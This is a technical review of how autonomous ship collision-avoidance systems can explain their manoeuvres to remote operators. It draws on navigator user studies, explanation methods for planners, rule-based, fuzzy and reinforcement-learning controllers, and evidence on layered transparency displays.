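A list derived from an analysis may still omit something that users find missing as soon as they sit down at the screen. In Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, seven final-year deck officer students saw almost none of the listed information, only a suggested route on the ECDIS and the usual chart, radar and AIS targets. The researchers told them that they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operations centre. When a ship needed help, the student went to its simulated bridge and had at least a minute before it had to manoeuvre. An experienced navigator had written the suggestions in advance and had deliberately made four of the eight worse than they could have been, though none led to a collision.

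With one other ship, the students could mostly understand the route by looking at the traffic and applying the COLREGs. Five of the seven found the reasoning much harder to follow when the system had to take more than one ship into account. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the students thought the system was proposing to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route actually went behind the first ship and only then turned to port, to leave more room for the second. The display could have prevented this misunderstanding by showing where each ship would be at each stage of the route and which ship each turn was for.

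On a scale from 0 to 100%, the students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasons at 87% on average, and the ease of understanding how it arrived at its suggestions at 59%. Their understanding of how the system built its picture of the situation scored only 40%. Two students said no suggestion had been misleading, so people cannot reliably recognise poor advice from the route alone.

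When asked how to improve the display, all seven participants requested a trial function that would simulate the manoeuvre and show its result. Four wanted to know which rule the system had applied and why it had rated the manoeuvre as correct. Three wanted to know which ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several possible actions ranked by priority. Another suggestion was to show two animations side by side, one with the suggested manoeuvre and one with no action.

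In a study by Aylward and colleagues, 19 Swedish navigators tried a system made by Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed and has a "play ahead" function, which simulates the manoeuvre on the ECDIS. Seven were fourth-year students, and the rest included officers, pilots and instructors. Each sailed three simulated encounters, some with the system and some without. They valued play ahead most and likened it to an improved version of the trial manoeuvre on ordinary radar.

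They also called the system a "black box". They wanted to know how and why it had produced its suggestions and what its capabilities and limits were, though they recognised that more information could overload them. They found it too focused on own ship because it did not account for encounters between the other ships. The list above also omits these encounters. If a third ship is about to force the target to turn, the target's steady course in the table is a poor prediction, so the report should also include the encounter between those two ships.

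Navigators tended to dismiss the system altogether when an early suggestion differed from their own plan, but they were more tolerant of later differences if the early suggestions had matched. A system that can justify its first unexpected suggestion may therefore keep operators from dismissing it.

The two groups largely confirm the list, but both studies mainly collected opinions after simulator sessions, and people can ask for information that does not help them. In a follow-up, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024), participants again preferred displays that helped them see what would happen next, but the added information did not improve every level of their situation awareness.

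### Where researchers agree and differ

Researchers largely agree on the core of the list. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) treat the system's decision and planned action as the minimum, with further information to show its reasoning. The students' display contained little more than this minimum, and their answers suggest that it is enough for one simple encounter but too little for two ships at once. Zhang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 studies, also want the operator to see both the decision and the reasons for it.

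Zhang and colleagues include confidence in the list of things that improve an operator's understanding. The displays from van de Merwe and colleagues report whether the sensors are working but give no margin of error for the closest point of approach (CPA). The 45° turn in the example is a reason to side with Zhang and colleagues on reporting uncertainty.

Proposals also differ in how they present alternatives. Zhang and colleagues favour a ranked list of manoeuvres that the operator can carry out, while Van de Merwe and colleagues show one planned manoeuvre and the area in which own ship can move. Older systems show the same difference. Aylward and colleagues describe NAVDEC, which plans a manoeuvre for the navigator, and Multi-ARPA, which gives a range of safe headings. A ranked list is quicker to act on, but every entry goes out of date as the ships approach each other. A range of headings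 leaves operators more to work out, but lets them test their own manoeuvre, which is useful if they distrust the system's choice.

Some proposals would also have the system show a score for how well a manoeuvre complies with the rules. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a display that names the rule and adds a compliance score. The rule's name is useful because the operator can check it against the traffic. A score of 0.8 is less useful because the operator cannot tell whether the turn lost points for being too late, too small or too close to another ship.

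An operator can use radar to check the closest point of approach (CPA) that a system reports, but has no similar way to check the weights it gives to collision risk, the rules and the planned route. Participants in one study cited by Zhang and colleagues considered the variables and their weights critical to their trust in a recommendation. Even so, weights are better suited to training and to the documents that an approving authority examines, where people have time to ask what would happen if the weights were different.

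The evidence does not establish how long the list should be. Zhang and colleagues find that explanations improve understanding more reliably than trust, and that extra layers of information do not consistently improve situation awareness. They also repeat another researcher's complaint that most guidance in this field is based on experience rather than experiments. A designer can justify each item in the table by naming the decision it supports. To show that operators could do without an item, the designer would have to remove it and test what they then miss.

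## Extracting reasons from the collision-avoidance algorithm

Most items on the previous section's list are measurements or predictions, which any collision-avoidance system can display. The reason for choosing one manoeuvre over another must come from the algorithm that chose it, and algorithms differ in what they can supply. A planner that compares manoeuvres using a cost function already calculates a number for each reason. A neural network that turns traffic data straight into a rudder angle produces no such numbers, so its designers must either build in something that yields reasons or train a second model to imitate the network.

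An explanation is faithful if it reports the computation that produced the action. An operator with four minutes cannot check this, because a sentence taken from the planner's own figures looks the same on the screen as a guess. The designer and the approving authority therefore have to check explanations for faithfulness beforehand.

### A planner that adds up costs

The planner that Jose and colleagues used adds up its penalties, or costs, for each candidate manoeuvre τ in a situation S:

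φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

Each f is the cost for one of seven objectives: collision risk, breaches of the COLREGs, a related transition cost, deviation from the autopilot's speed, deviation from its course, change from the previous speed and change from the previous course.

The total is a sum of seven terms, so the difference between any two manoeuvres' totals splits into seven smaller differences, each a possible reason for choosing one manoeuvre over the other. A planner that discarded every rule-breaking manoeuvre before comparing the rest would have no such figure for the rules and could report only that it had discarded a manoeuvre.

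The table applies a simplified version to the example. In this version, own ship turns instantly when the alert sounds, without changing speed. The CPAs are calculated, but the costs are invented for illustration. The table leaves out the three costs that would be zero throughout.

| | Hold 000° | 30° to starboard | 60° to starboard | 30° to port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPA | 0.14 miles | 0.92 miles | 1.93 miles | 1.20 miles |
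| Collision risk | 80 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Breach of the rules | 30 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Deviation from planned course | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Change from previous course | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| **Total cost** | **110** | **20** | **23** | **54** |

The planner chooses the 30° turn to starboard because it has the lowest total penalty. The port turn would leave more room, but the penalty for crossing ahead of the other vessel outweighs that benefit.

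### From costs to a sentence

A contrastive explanation says why one manoeuvre was chosen instead of another, which is called the foil. Jose and colleagues' method produces such an explanation in five steps.

1. **Choose the foils.** The software always compares the chosen manoeuvre with the original route. It also picks an alternative of a kind that navigators talk about, such as a port turn, a starboard turn, a lower speed, or a course closer to or farther from the route. Among all the candidates of that kind, it takes the one with the lowest total cost. The foil is therefore the best port turn the planner could find, which in the example is the 30° one.
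2. **Keep only the costs on which the chosen manoeuvre is better.** Compared with the port turn, the starboard turn is worse on collision risk (12 against 6) and equal on both course costs. Only the breach of the rules remains.
3. **Pick the largest gain.** Compared with holding course, the starboard turn gains 68 points on collision risk and 30 on the rules, so the software picks collision risk.
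4. **Translate the cost.** A gain of 68 points means nothing to an officer. The software replaces collision risk with the CPA and a breach of the rules with the rule's number. For a deviation from the route, it gives the change of course or speed.
5. **Fill in a text template.** In the example, the operator might read "Original route: CPA 0.14 miles instead of 0.92" and "Port turn: breaches Rule 15".

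These sentences are useful only if they appear before the ship turns. The software therefore simulates own ship and the other vessels five seconds ahead, runs the planner again, and repeats this until the simulated planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed. It then produces the explanation for that future moment. The simulation has a time limit because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go.

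The simulation would need to run 25 five-second steps ahead to cover the prompt operator's 125 seconds, and 58 steps to cover the slow operator's 290 seconds. The target travels 1.2 miles in those 290 seconds. If it turns during that time, the real planner may choose a different manoeuvre from the simulated one. The display would then have to withdraw the old explanation, or the operator might approve a turn for a reason that no longer applies.

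### What a contrastive explanation omits

The explanation "Port turn: breaches Rule 15" is true and comes from the planner's own figures. Although the software writes it after the planner has finished, it is faithful but incomplete. Step 2 is designed to remove the best argument for the port turn, which is that the ships would pass more than a quarter of a mile farther apart. An operator who works out the wider CPA independently may suspect that the system has missed it.

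The omission matters more when the planner is wrong. Suppose a designer had set the rule penalty for the port turn at 4 points instead of 40. The port turn's total would then be 18 points, and the planner would choose it even though own ship should avoid it. Its only advantage over the starboard turn is lower collision risk, so the operator would read "Starboard turn: CPA 0.92 miles instead of 1.20". That message is accurate, but it leaves out Rule 15 because the method never mentions a criterion on which the chosen manoeuvre is worse.

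Something similar happens if the foil is the 60° turn to starboard. The algorithm prefers the 30° turn because it is the smaller course change, so the explanation would give that reason and omit the difference in CPA. But the operator needs to know that difference, because if the target's true course is 267° rather than 270°, the 30° turn gives a CPA of only 0.82 miles, which is below the owner's limit.

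A designer could fix this by always showing the largest loss next to the largest gain: "Port turn: passes 0.28 miles wider but crosses ahead (Rule 15)". Jose and colleagues gave only one reason per foil to avoid overloading the operator, and did not compare this with a two-sided version. The extra half-line seems worth the time it takes to read, because it would let the operator see when the planner's criteria are badly weighted.

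The foil also has to be one of the planner's candidates, each of which adds a single constant change of course and speed. An officer who is thinking of slowing down now and turning in two minutes would therefore get no answer about that plan. The explanation cannot correct for what the system has failed to detect, either. If the sensors missed the second ship from the time budget section, the operator would still read "CPA 0.92 miles" for a turn that brings own ship too close to that vessel.

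### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tried the explanations on four experienced mariners who held or had held management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched four videos of simulated traffic on a ferry route in calm conditions. The videos showed the proposed manoeuvre, the original route and one alternative, with a contrastive explanation for each comparison. The researchers chose the type of alternative for each encounter themselves. The other ships sailed in straight lines and never gave way, and the system had exact data on their positions.

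The participants could pause and rewind the video, though the researchers reminded them that the situation was time-critical. They then wrote down whether they accepted or declined the manoeuvre.

| Encounter | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| One ship, head-on | 4 | 0 |
| One ship, crossing | 4 | 0 |
| Two ships, both head-on | 1 | 3 |
| Two ships crossing, giving way to one and standing on for the other | 3 | 1 |

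The three who declined in the third encounter wanted to contact the other vessels and make a different manoeuvre that breaks a COLREGs rule. The fourth found the comparison with the alternative helpful and accepted. Pointing out the breach would hardly have persuaded the other three, since they already intended to depart from the rule by agreement. The planner's cost function has no term for what ships might agree by radio, so reasons extracted from it cannot address their plan.

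Afterwards, the participants answered six questions on scales from 0 to 10. They rated the explanations as helpful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the information was sufficient for accepting or declining a manoeuvre. This may be partly because the interface lacked the ECDIS, ARPA and camera views that navigators are used to. Their answers about reacting quickly suggested a higher workload.

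The participants' comments help explain the ratings. One participant paid little attention to the text in the first encounter because the drawn trajectory was enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. One expected them to matter more on large, heavy ships, where a poor choice is harder to undo. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. Opinions differed on when the explanations should appear, so the researchers suggest providing them on request.

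One participant saw no need for alternatives that reduce speed, because officers rarely slow down to avoid a collision. That may be true of officers on a bridge, but an operator who has just switched to an unfamiliar ship may need the extra time that slowing down gives.

The study cannot show that contrastive explanations make operators faster, because participants could stop the clock, the researchers did not measure reaction speed, and nobody supervised the same encounters without explanations for comparison. The remark about shorter reaction times is one person's expectation. The researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong, so the results do not show whether explanations help people reject bad manoeuvres. Four qualified people found the comparisons understandable and mostly welcome, though Jose and colleagues warn that some of the approval may come from novelty. This is still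 a reasonable basis for a timed experiment.

### Rules as logic

A designer who wants the explanation to follow the COLREGs closely can write the rules directly into the software. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues, in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*, did this in Prolog, a language in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives conclusions from them. In the example, the facts would include that the target is to starboard, that both ships are power-driven and that they will pass close to each other. The program would conclude that the encounter is a crossing and that own ship must give way.

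The program records every fact it has confirmed and turns them into short sentences. A user can choose a summary, a more detailed version or the full list of facts. The full list is strictly faithful because the conclusion follows from exactly those facts.

El-Mihoub and colleagues tested the program on 55 standard encounters, and the results depended on how wide a sector they counted as "ahead". When they used the program to check a stated encounter type from both ships' points of view, every answer was right if the sector extended between 7.25° and 8.75° either side of the bow. With a narrower sector it missed head-on encounters, and with a wider one it missed crossings. They found the best sector width using the same encounters they used to measure accuracy, so the perfect score is probably optimistic. The operator should see the angle and the threshold whenever an encounter is near the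 boundary, because the listed fact "target is ahead" hides a choice that the COLREGs leave open.

The explanations have a different weakness, which is that their wording can mislead even when the system classifies the encounter correctly. In the code that the paper prints for the crossing summary, the template says that a vessel crossing from the other's starboard side must give way. Rule 15 puts that duty on the other vessel. In the example, the operator would read that the target must give way and might wait for it to turn. This may be a slip in the printed version, since one of the sample explanations assigns the duty correctly. But a programmer wrote the sentence separately from the logic, and the accuracy test covered only the classification, so the test could not catch this kind of error. Every system that uses text templates, including the cost-based planner, needs a separate check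 of its wording.

Explaining a decision by citing a rule is harder when an encounter involves several ships. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that the COLREGs assign duties only between pairs of vessels, and proposes a way to extend them to any number of vessels. El-Mihoub and colleagues evaluate each pair independently. In the fourth encounter of the officers' study, that approach would require own ship to give way to one ship and stand on for the other. Each duty is correct for its pair, but own ship cannot alter its course and hold it at the same time, and the operator cannot learn from either rule number how the system resolved the conflict.

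### Fuzzy rules

Fuzzy logic avoids some sharp boundaries by letting a statement such as "the target will pass close" be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A small change in an angle or distance then changes the result only slightly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Surface Vessels by Fuzzy-Based Collision Avoidance System* (2023) presents fuzzy logic as an alternative to black-box machine learning.

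Suppose a designer defines a CPA below 0.5 miles as fully "close". A TCPA of 6 minutes is fully "soon" and one of 18 minutes is fully "later", with a gradual change in between. In the example, the CPA of 0.14 miles is fully close, and the TCPA of 11.6 minutes is "soon" to a degree of 0.53 and "later" to a degree of 0.47. Two rules then apply:

- if a target to starboard will pass close, and soon, turn 60° to starboard;
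- if a target to starboard will pass close, but later, turn 20° to starboard.

The system weights each turn by how strongly its rule applies, giving a combined turn of about 41° (0.53 × 60° + 0.47 × 20°).

An operator can read both rules and see how the system arrived at 41°. If the display showed only the stronger rule, the operator would see a reason for a 60° turn beside a proposal for 41°. The explanation becomes harder to follow as more rules apply. Under time pressure, a dozen rules that each apply slightly are as hard to follow as a list of costs. The decision also depends heavily on how "close" and "soon" are defined, which the wording of the rule does not show.

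Reasons are harder to extract from fuzzy rules learned from data than from hand-written ones. *Learning human collision avoidance behavior for autonomous ships* (2026) describes fuzzy models trained on navigators' behaviour in a bridge simulator, with separate models for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters. In three simulated cases, the models' rudder commands closely resembled those of human navigators. However, the researchers had to run a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output varies with each input, to find out which inputs mattered. Geometry had the most influence in crossing and overtaking encounters, while several inputs interacted in head-on ones. This analysis is useful to an approving authority, but it describes the model's general behaviour and cannot tell an operator why the ship is turning now.

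### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the designer sets rewards and penalties, and a neural network learns from many simulated attempts which actions earn the most reward. After training, there is no table of candidate actions and their costs for the software to read.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, changed the structure of such a controller so that it yields some reasons. One network, the actor, picks a rudder angle of up to 5° either way every five seconds. A second network, the critic, estimates how much future reward an action will bring, and the actor learns from these estimates. A standard critic produces a single value for the whole situation. Theirs produces one value for progress towards the destination and one for each surrounding ship, and adds them up:

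Q = Q(destination) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

A low value for a ship means that the critic rates it as dangerous, so a display could colour each target by its value. The software can also compare the chosen rudder angle with steering straight ahead, which acts like the foil in a contrastive explanation. At 600 seconds in one simulated encounter, own ship turned right, and the comparison showed a gain in collision avoidance. At 750 seconds it turned left, and the comparison showed a gain in progress towards the destination, with slightly more danger. An operator with only a chart could have mistaken the second turn for another avoiding manoeuvre.

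The critic does compute these values, but in operation the actor picks the rudder angle. The two should usually agree because the actor was trained using the critic's values. In an unfamiliar encounter they might not, and the operator would then see a danger value that had little to do with the turn. Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that such interpretations may not match the AI's actual intentions.

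They therefore added an attention mechanism to the actor. It gives every other ship a weight in the decision, and the weights always add up to 1, which can mislead operators in a new way. Once own ship had avoided all the collisions in the simulation, a harmless overtaking ship received almost all the attention because the weights still had to add up to 1. In the two-ship example, the target would have a weight of 1 from first detection to last, however far away it was.

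To correct for this, Yoshioka and Hashimoto multiply each ship's attention by its danger value and call the result the "intention". At about 600 seconds in the simulated encounter, the intention agrees with the comparison against steering straight, but the two measures follow different trends between 200 and 500 seconds. They leave judging between the two to future work with experts. Until then, a designer choosing which measure to show operators as the explanation would not know which one is right.

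An attention value can draw an operator's eye to a relevant ship, but it is weak evidence of why the controller acted. In *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026), a study of cars, the share of a driving agent's attention on other road users rose from 3.9% at low collision risk to 6.8% at high risk. These figures cover the 16 scenarios where attention clearly responded to risk. In 19 others, attention or risk varied too little to show a link. Higher risk can also coincide with more vehicles nearby, which would raise their share of attention anyway.

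The reward also limits what the controller can explain. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's reward applies a penalty when another ship enters an area around own ship that reaches 6.4 ship lengths ahead and 1.6 behind, and it contains no term for the COLREGs. If own ship in the example were their 340-metre vessel, both 30° turns would keep the target outside this area. The collision part of the reward would then not favour starboard over port, and the operator could not learn from a display of danger or attention that one of the turns breaks Rule 15.

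A controller trained on the rules may still not follow them in every encounter. The controller in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) normally passed behind a crossing ship, but when the other ship approached at an angle of more than 45°, it crossed ahead with a good margin. Its developers found this by running simulations at different angles. The target in the example is on a bearing of 047° and a course at right angles to own ship's, so it is probably beyond the cut-off. An operator who had seen this controller pass behind ten ships would reasonably expect it to do so again, but it would probably cross ahead.

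Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested their method in simulation, not on seafarers. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Explainable AI for ship navigation raises trust, decreases human error* (2025) therefore claims more in its title than the research supports. Hashimoto is more careful in the text, where he says he thinks explaining the AI's judgements can earn the trust of maritime workers.

### A simpler model that imitates the network

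A designer who cannot change a network can train a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates it. In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) did this for a network that docks a ship in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The network takes in nine values, such as the distance to the berth and the ship's speed, and controls the force and direction of three thrusters.

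The surrogate is a linear model tree. It applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single inputs, such as whether the distance to an obstacle is below some value, and the results lead to one of many end points, called leaves. Each leaf holds a simple formula that predicts what the network will do. The tree runs alongside the network but does not steer the ship. It shows how much each input contributed to its prediction.

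A made-up leaf for the collision example shows what such a report contains. Suppose the tree has already asked whether the target is to starboard and whether the CPA is below 0.5 miles, and the leaf then predicts:

turn to starboard = 60° − 5 × range in miles − 1 × TCPA in minutes

With a range of 4.1 miles and a TCPA of 11.6 minutes, the predicted turn is about 28°. The method gives range 64% of the credit (20.5° of the 32.1° reduction) and TCPA 36%, but both reduce the turn. The ship turns at all because of the 60° constant, which gets no credit because the method leaves constants out. The method also leaves out the questions on the way to the leaf, which contain the two facts an officer would name first: the target is to starboard and will pass too close. If a leaf contained only a constant, the operator would get no explanation.

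The second difficulty is that the tree may misrepresent the network. The first version had 681 leaves and average errors of about 8% to 9% of each control's range. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, improved on this by making the tree branch on position and heading first, then obstacles, then speed. A tree with 312 leaves reduced the average errors to about 1% to 2%. Small errors at each step can still add up to a different outcome. When the researchers let the trees steer from a starting point near the harbour's edge, all three trees they compared failed, while the network docked safely.

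In the first version, the tree and the network differed most in runs where the network itself failed, so the explanation would be least reliable when the operator most needed it. Gjærum and colleagues suggest raising an alarm when the two diverge. This may be the most useful role for a surrogate when an operator has only minutes, since the operator would not have to interpret percentages. Nobody has yet shown how many false alarms it would cause.

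Gjærum and colleagues simplify the inputs for seafarers into four groups: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. They warn that a high score for speed means speed influenced the action, not that the ship is going fast, and an operator in a hurry could easily confuse the two. Adding up the scores for the different thruster controls also hides whether an input pushed an action up or down. They had not tested the display on users, and the docking network does not account for the COLREGs, so any use in collision avoidance would require further work.

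They also raise the possibility of letting the tree steer. The contributions would then be correct by definition, because the tree would make the decision. Their trees did not yet dock as well as the network, so a designer would give up some performance for faithful explanations. That trade-off could make sense on a ship whose operator must judge each manoeuvre.

Other widely used methods, such as LIME and SHAP, change the inputs slightly and measure how the output changes. Gjærum and colleagues object that SHAP is slow and treats the inputs as independent, and that both methods can test the network on unrealistic data. Unrealistic data are especially likely in collision avoidance because CPA follows from the positions and velocities of the two ships. A test that changes only the CPA therefore describes an encounter that cannot exist. Yoshioka and Hashimoto's controller takes all of these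 values as inputs.

Some methods are too slow for live use, however faithful their explanations are. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022) requires explanations used during live operation to be generated in real time. It covers counterfactual explanations, which describe how the situation would have had to differ for the system to act otherwise. In the example, the operator could learn how much farther away the target would have had to pass for own ship to hold its course.

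### Checking the manoeuvre without the controller's reasons

An operator deciding whether to stop a turn first needs to know whether it is safe and lawful. Software can check this without determining why the network chose the turn. It can run the network forward in simulation to find which way own ship will turn, then calculate the CPA and apply the rules both for that turn and for one to the other side. If a learned controller were about to turn to port in the example, the operator could read "Turn to 330°: CPA 1.20 miles, crosses ahead of target, contrary to Rule 15". El-Mihoub and colleagues likewise see promise in combining rule-based software with reinforcement learning.

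The simulation still relies on the sensors and assumes the target will keep its course, and the check needs its own tests. The screen should label the result as a check, because an operator who mistook "CPA 1.20 miles" for the controller's reason would expect the controller to choose the wider pass next time, which the network does not guarantee.

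## Deciding how much to show and in what order

Reasons can help an operator understand a manoeuvre, but each one takes time to read. In the two-ship example, the system waits 150 seconds before it turns 60° to starboard. A prompt operator on a fast link needs 125 seconds to respond, which leaves 25 seconds for reading. If the reasons take 30 seconds to read, an operator who objects to the turn will stop it about five seconds after it has begun.

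The designer could give the operator more time to read by starting the turn later. Waiting another 30 seconds would lower the closest point of approach (CPA) from 1.17 miles to about 1.08, which is still above the owner's minimum of about 0.9. A tighter encounter would not allow that delay, so the designer has to choose which reasons are worth the operator's time and which items the operator should see first.

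### Decision first, reasons second

Van de Merwe and colleagues divide the information on their radar display into three transparency layers, based on the four-stage model of processing. The first layer shows the system's decision and planned track. The second adds the analysis behind the decision, and the third adds the sensor data. The software works in the opposite order, since it has to detect a ship before it can decide how to respond.

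Van de Merwe and colleagues reverse the order, showing the planned track first, then the analysis, then the data, because an operator probably wants to know first whether the system can avoid the collision. An operator who is satisfied with the track can stop there, and one who thinks it looks wrong can check the analysis and, if that does not explain it, the data. The researchers expected that showing everything at once would overload the operator, and that showing a single item would reveal too little of the system's reasoning. They offer this order as a plausible starting point, not a tested result.

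*Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control* (Berning, 2021) reports a small experiment that compared two orders of presenting information. Both versions added the constraints that guided a path-planning algorithm to a display for rerouting aircraft. One started from the system's goal and worked down to the physical details, and the other started from the details. The ten participants understood the algorithm better when either version showed them more. They answered questions about the system's strategy better with the goal-first version, but found the detail-first version more useful for predicting the system's reasons for particular decisions.

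These two orders do not exactly match the ship display's layers, and Berning used only static situations, but the result suggests that the best order depends on the operator's task. With four minutes left, the operator mainly needs to understand what the ship is about to do, which favours showing the decision first. A trainee learning how the system will behave in other situations might do better starting with the details.

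Putting the decision first is also risky because an operator who has seen a sensible-looking turn has little reason to look for a ship the sensors missed. The only clue might be a failed sensor listed in the third layer. The designer should therefore treat the layers as a default order and move any item to the front if it could change the decision.

### The three layers in the example

The first layer shows own ship's planned track, which runs north for about 0.6 miles, curves to 060° and passes behind the target before returning to the route. The letters GW and the present and next course and speed appear beside the track, and the target appears as an ordinary radar symbol. This is enough for the operator to see which way own ship will turn, how far and when. The first layer should also show the time left to intervene, so that the operator knows whether there is time to open the other layers.

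The second layer colours the target red and labels it as a motor vessel in a crossing encounter. The operator can now see the CPA of 0.14 miles that makes the turn necessary. The marker around own ship is open on every side because there is no other traffic. A designer could add one line about the rejected 30° turn for operators who wonder why the planned turn is so large.

The third layer adds almost nothing to the decision in this encounter. It shows that the target has been detected and classified, and that the radar, AIS and camera are working.

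The deeper layers are more useful when the plan looks wrong. If the planned track ran straight north, a neutral colour on the target in the second layer would suggest that the system had made a wrong calculation, while a missing mark in the third would suggest that it had not detected the target. An operator who finds a wrong calculation can order the turn and check the sensors later, but if the system missed the target, it may have missed others too.

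### What the layers did for 34 navigators

The main test of this display is an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*. They asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

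Situation awareness improved as transparency increased, and mental workload did not rise. But the navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time at every level of transparency, except that Level 2 awareness (understanding) did not fall when the navigators had more information about the system.

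These results make it hard for the designer to decide whether to show reasons in complex traffic, where they help understanding most but operators are already slower. Van de Merwe and colleagues draw the same conclusion and advise developers to be careful about extending transparency to time-critical uses.

In the traffic situations that van de Merwe and colleagues developed for this work, "complex" meant only that obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres, while "simple" meant that own ship could manoeuvre in any direction. Own ship was never in conflict with more than one vessel, so it never had to give way to one ship while standing on for another. The four officers in the study by Jose and colleagues did face such encounters, which would probably take longer to understand.

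The experiment also measured interpretation, so it cannot show whether the navigators would have stopped a bad manoeuvre in time. It does show that reading reasons adds time to "understanding the situation", the step for which the prompt operator has 60 seconds. The 30 seconds assumed at the start of this section would lengthen that step by half and cut the prompt operator's margin before the last effective turn from 130 seconds to 100. The slow operator, who already misses that deadline by 35 seconds, would miss it by 65, and the 60° turn would then achieve a CPA of about 0.68 miles instead of 0.77. A designer would have to replace the 30 seconds with a time measured on the actual display, because reading time depends on the wording and layout as much as on the number of reasons.

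### Looking ahead and becoming passive

In their follow-up experiment, Madsen and colleagues built their layers from labels, diagrams and simulations, each intended to support some part of the user's situation awareness. They tested them with nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator. In *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, a 2024 presentation, Madsen shows an example in which the layers follow the three levels of situation awareness. This example sorts the items by what the operator has to achieve, whereas van de Merwe and colleagues sort them by what the software does.

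The participants' preference for layers that look ahead fits Madsen's presentation, which reports better performance and improved level 3 awareness with the layers and names the system's projection as the most important thing to show. Both designs put the future track near the top of the list, one because of an argument about supervisors and the other because users liked it. Their agreement is less independent than it looks, because van de Merwe also co-wrote the follow-up study.

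The gains in awareness were uneven, and participants also tended towards passive decision-making. This may be because an operator who watches a simulation of the ships passing safely sees no reason to work out an alternative. That does no harm while the system is right, but if the plan is based on faulty data, a simulation built on the same data will still show the ships passing safely.

*Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) gives some idea of when information makes people passive. It describes experiments in which participants supervised a three-vehicle military convoy while a software agent suggested route changes. In the first experiment, where participants had information about the current route but none about the suggested one, seeing some of the agent's reasoning made them less likely to accept bad suggestions. Adding more information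 that was ambiguous made them more complacent again, and their performance fell.

In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and access to the reasoning made little difference. Ambiguous information again reduced performance, and this time participants also decided faster. A designer who looked only at decision times might have mistaken this for an improvement.

The ship should show an item only if the operator can tell what follows from it. "CPA 1.17 miles (1.06 to 1.29)" is worth showing because the whole range lies above the owner's limit. "Confidence 80%" should be left out because the operator cannot tell whether the doubt concerns the target's course, its type or the choice of turn.

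In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested something close to the second kind of item. Participants did a simplified ship-collision task with an imperfect decision aid. In one experiment, half of them also saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation, but this brought no benefit. Participants also followed the aid less often on the harder problems, apparently because its errors there had reduced their trust in it.

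### Results from other control rooms

Most of the evidence comes from outside shipping. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical work, about half of them military, and groups them by the participants' task.

| Participants' task | Experiments | Effect of showing more |
|---|---|---|
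| Accept or reject the system's proposals | 6 | Better judgement of proposals in three; response times rose in one, fell in two and stayed the same in one; no change in workload |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance, with awareness the same or better and workload often lower; some clear exceptions |
| Monitor only | 6 | No clear pattern |

A ship's operator does the first two tasks, so the review is encouraging on the whole. None of the nine studies that measured situation awareness found that it fell. Only two of the 17 found a higher workload; participants looked at the display for longer in one and had more text to read in the other. A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, summarised by Pharmer and colleagues, also found average improvements, large for accuracy and medium for speed.

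The clearest exception comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson report three control-room experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. The first two tested transparency for the automation of individual components. The displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and operators responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less demanding. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where spoken feedback covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

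In the third experiment, a software agent ran procedures for the whole plant, and separate displays listed what it was doing and had done. The benefits disappeared, and van de Merwe and colleagues report that operators detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks than without these displays. They suggest that the operators may not have had the capacity to follow the plant and the agent at once, and that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant.

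That agent is more like a collision-avoidance system than a single automatic valve is. On a ship, the equivalent mistake would be to put explanations on a separate screen beside the radar. An operator reading why own ship was going to turn might not notice that the target had already turned. Drawing the reason on the radar or chart, next to the ship it concerns, avoids some of this competition for the operator's attention.

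Results from air traffic control are more favourable. In one reviewed experiment, participants accepted or rejected automated advice for keeping aircraft apart, and greater transparency led to fewer separation conflicts. In another, airline pilots on the ground evaluated proposed diversions and made fewer checks when they saw more of the system's reasoning.

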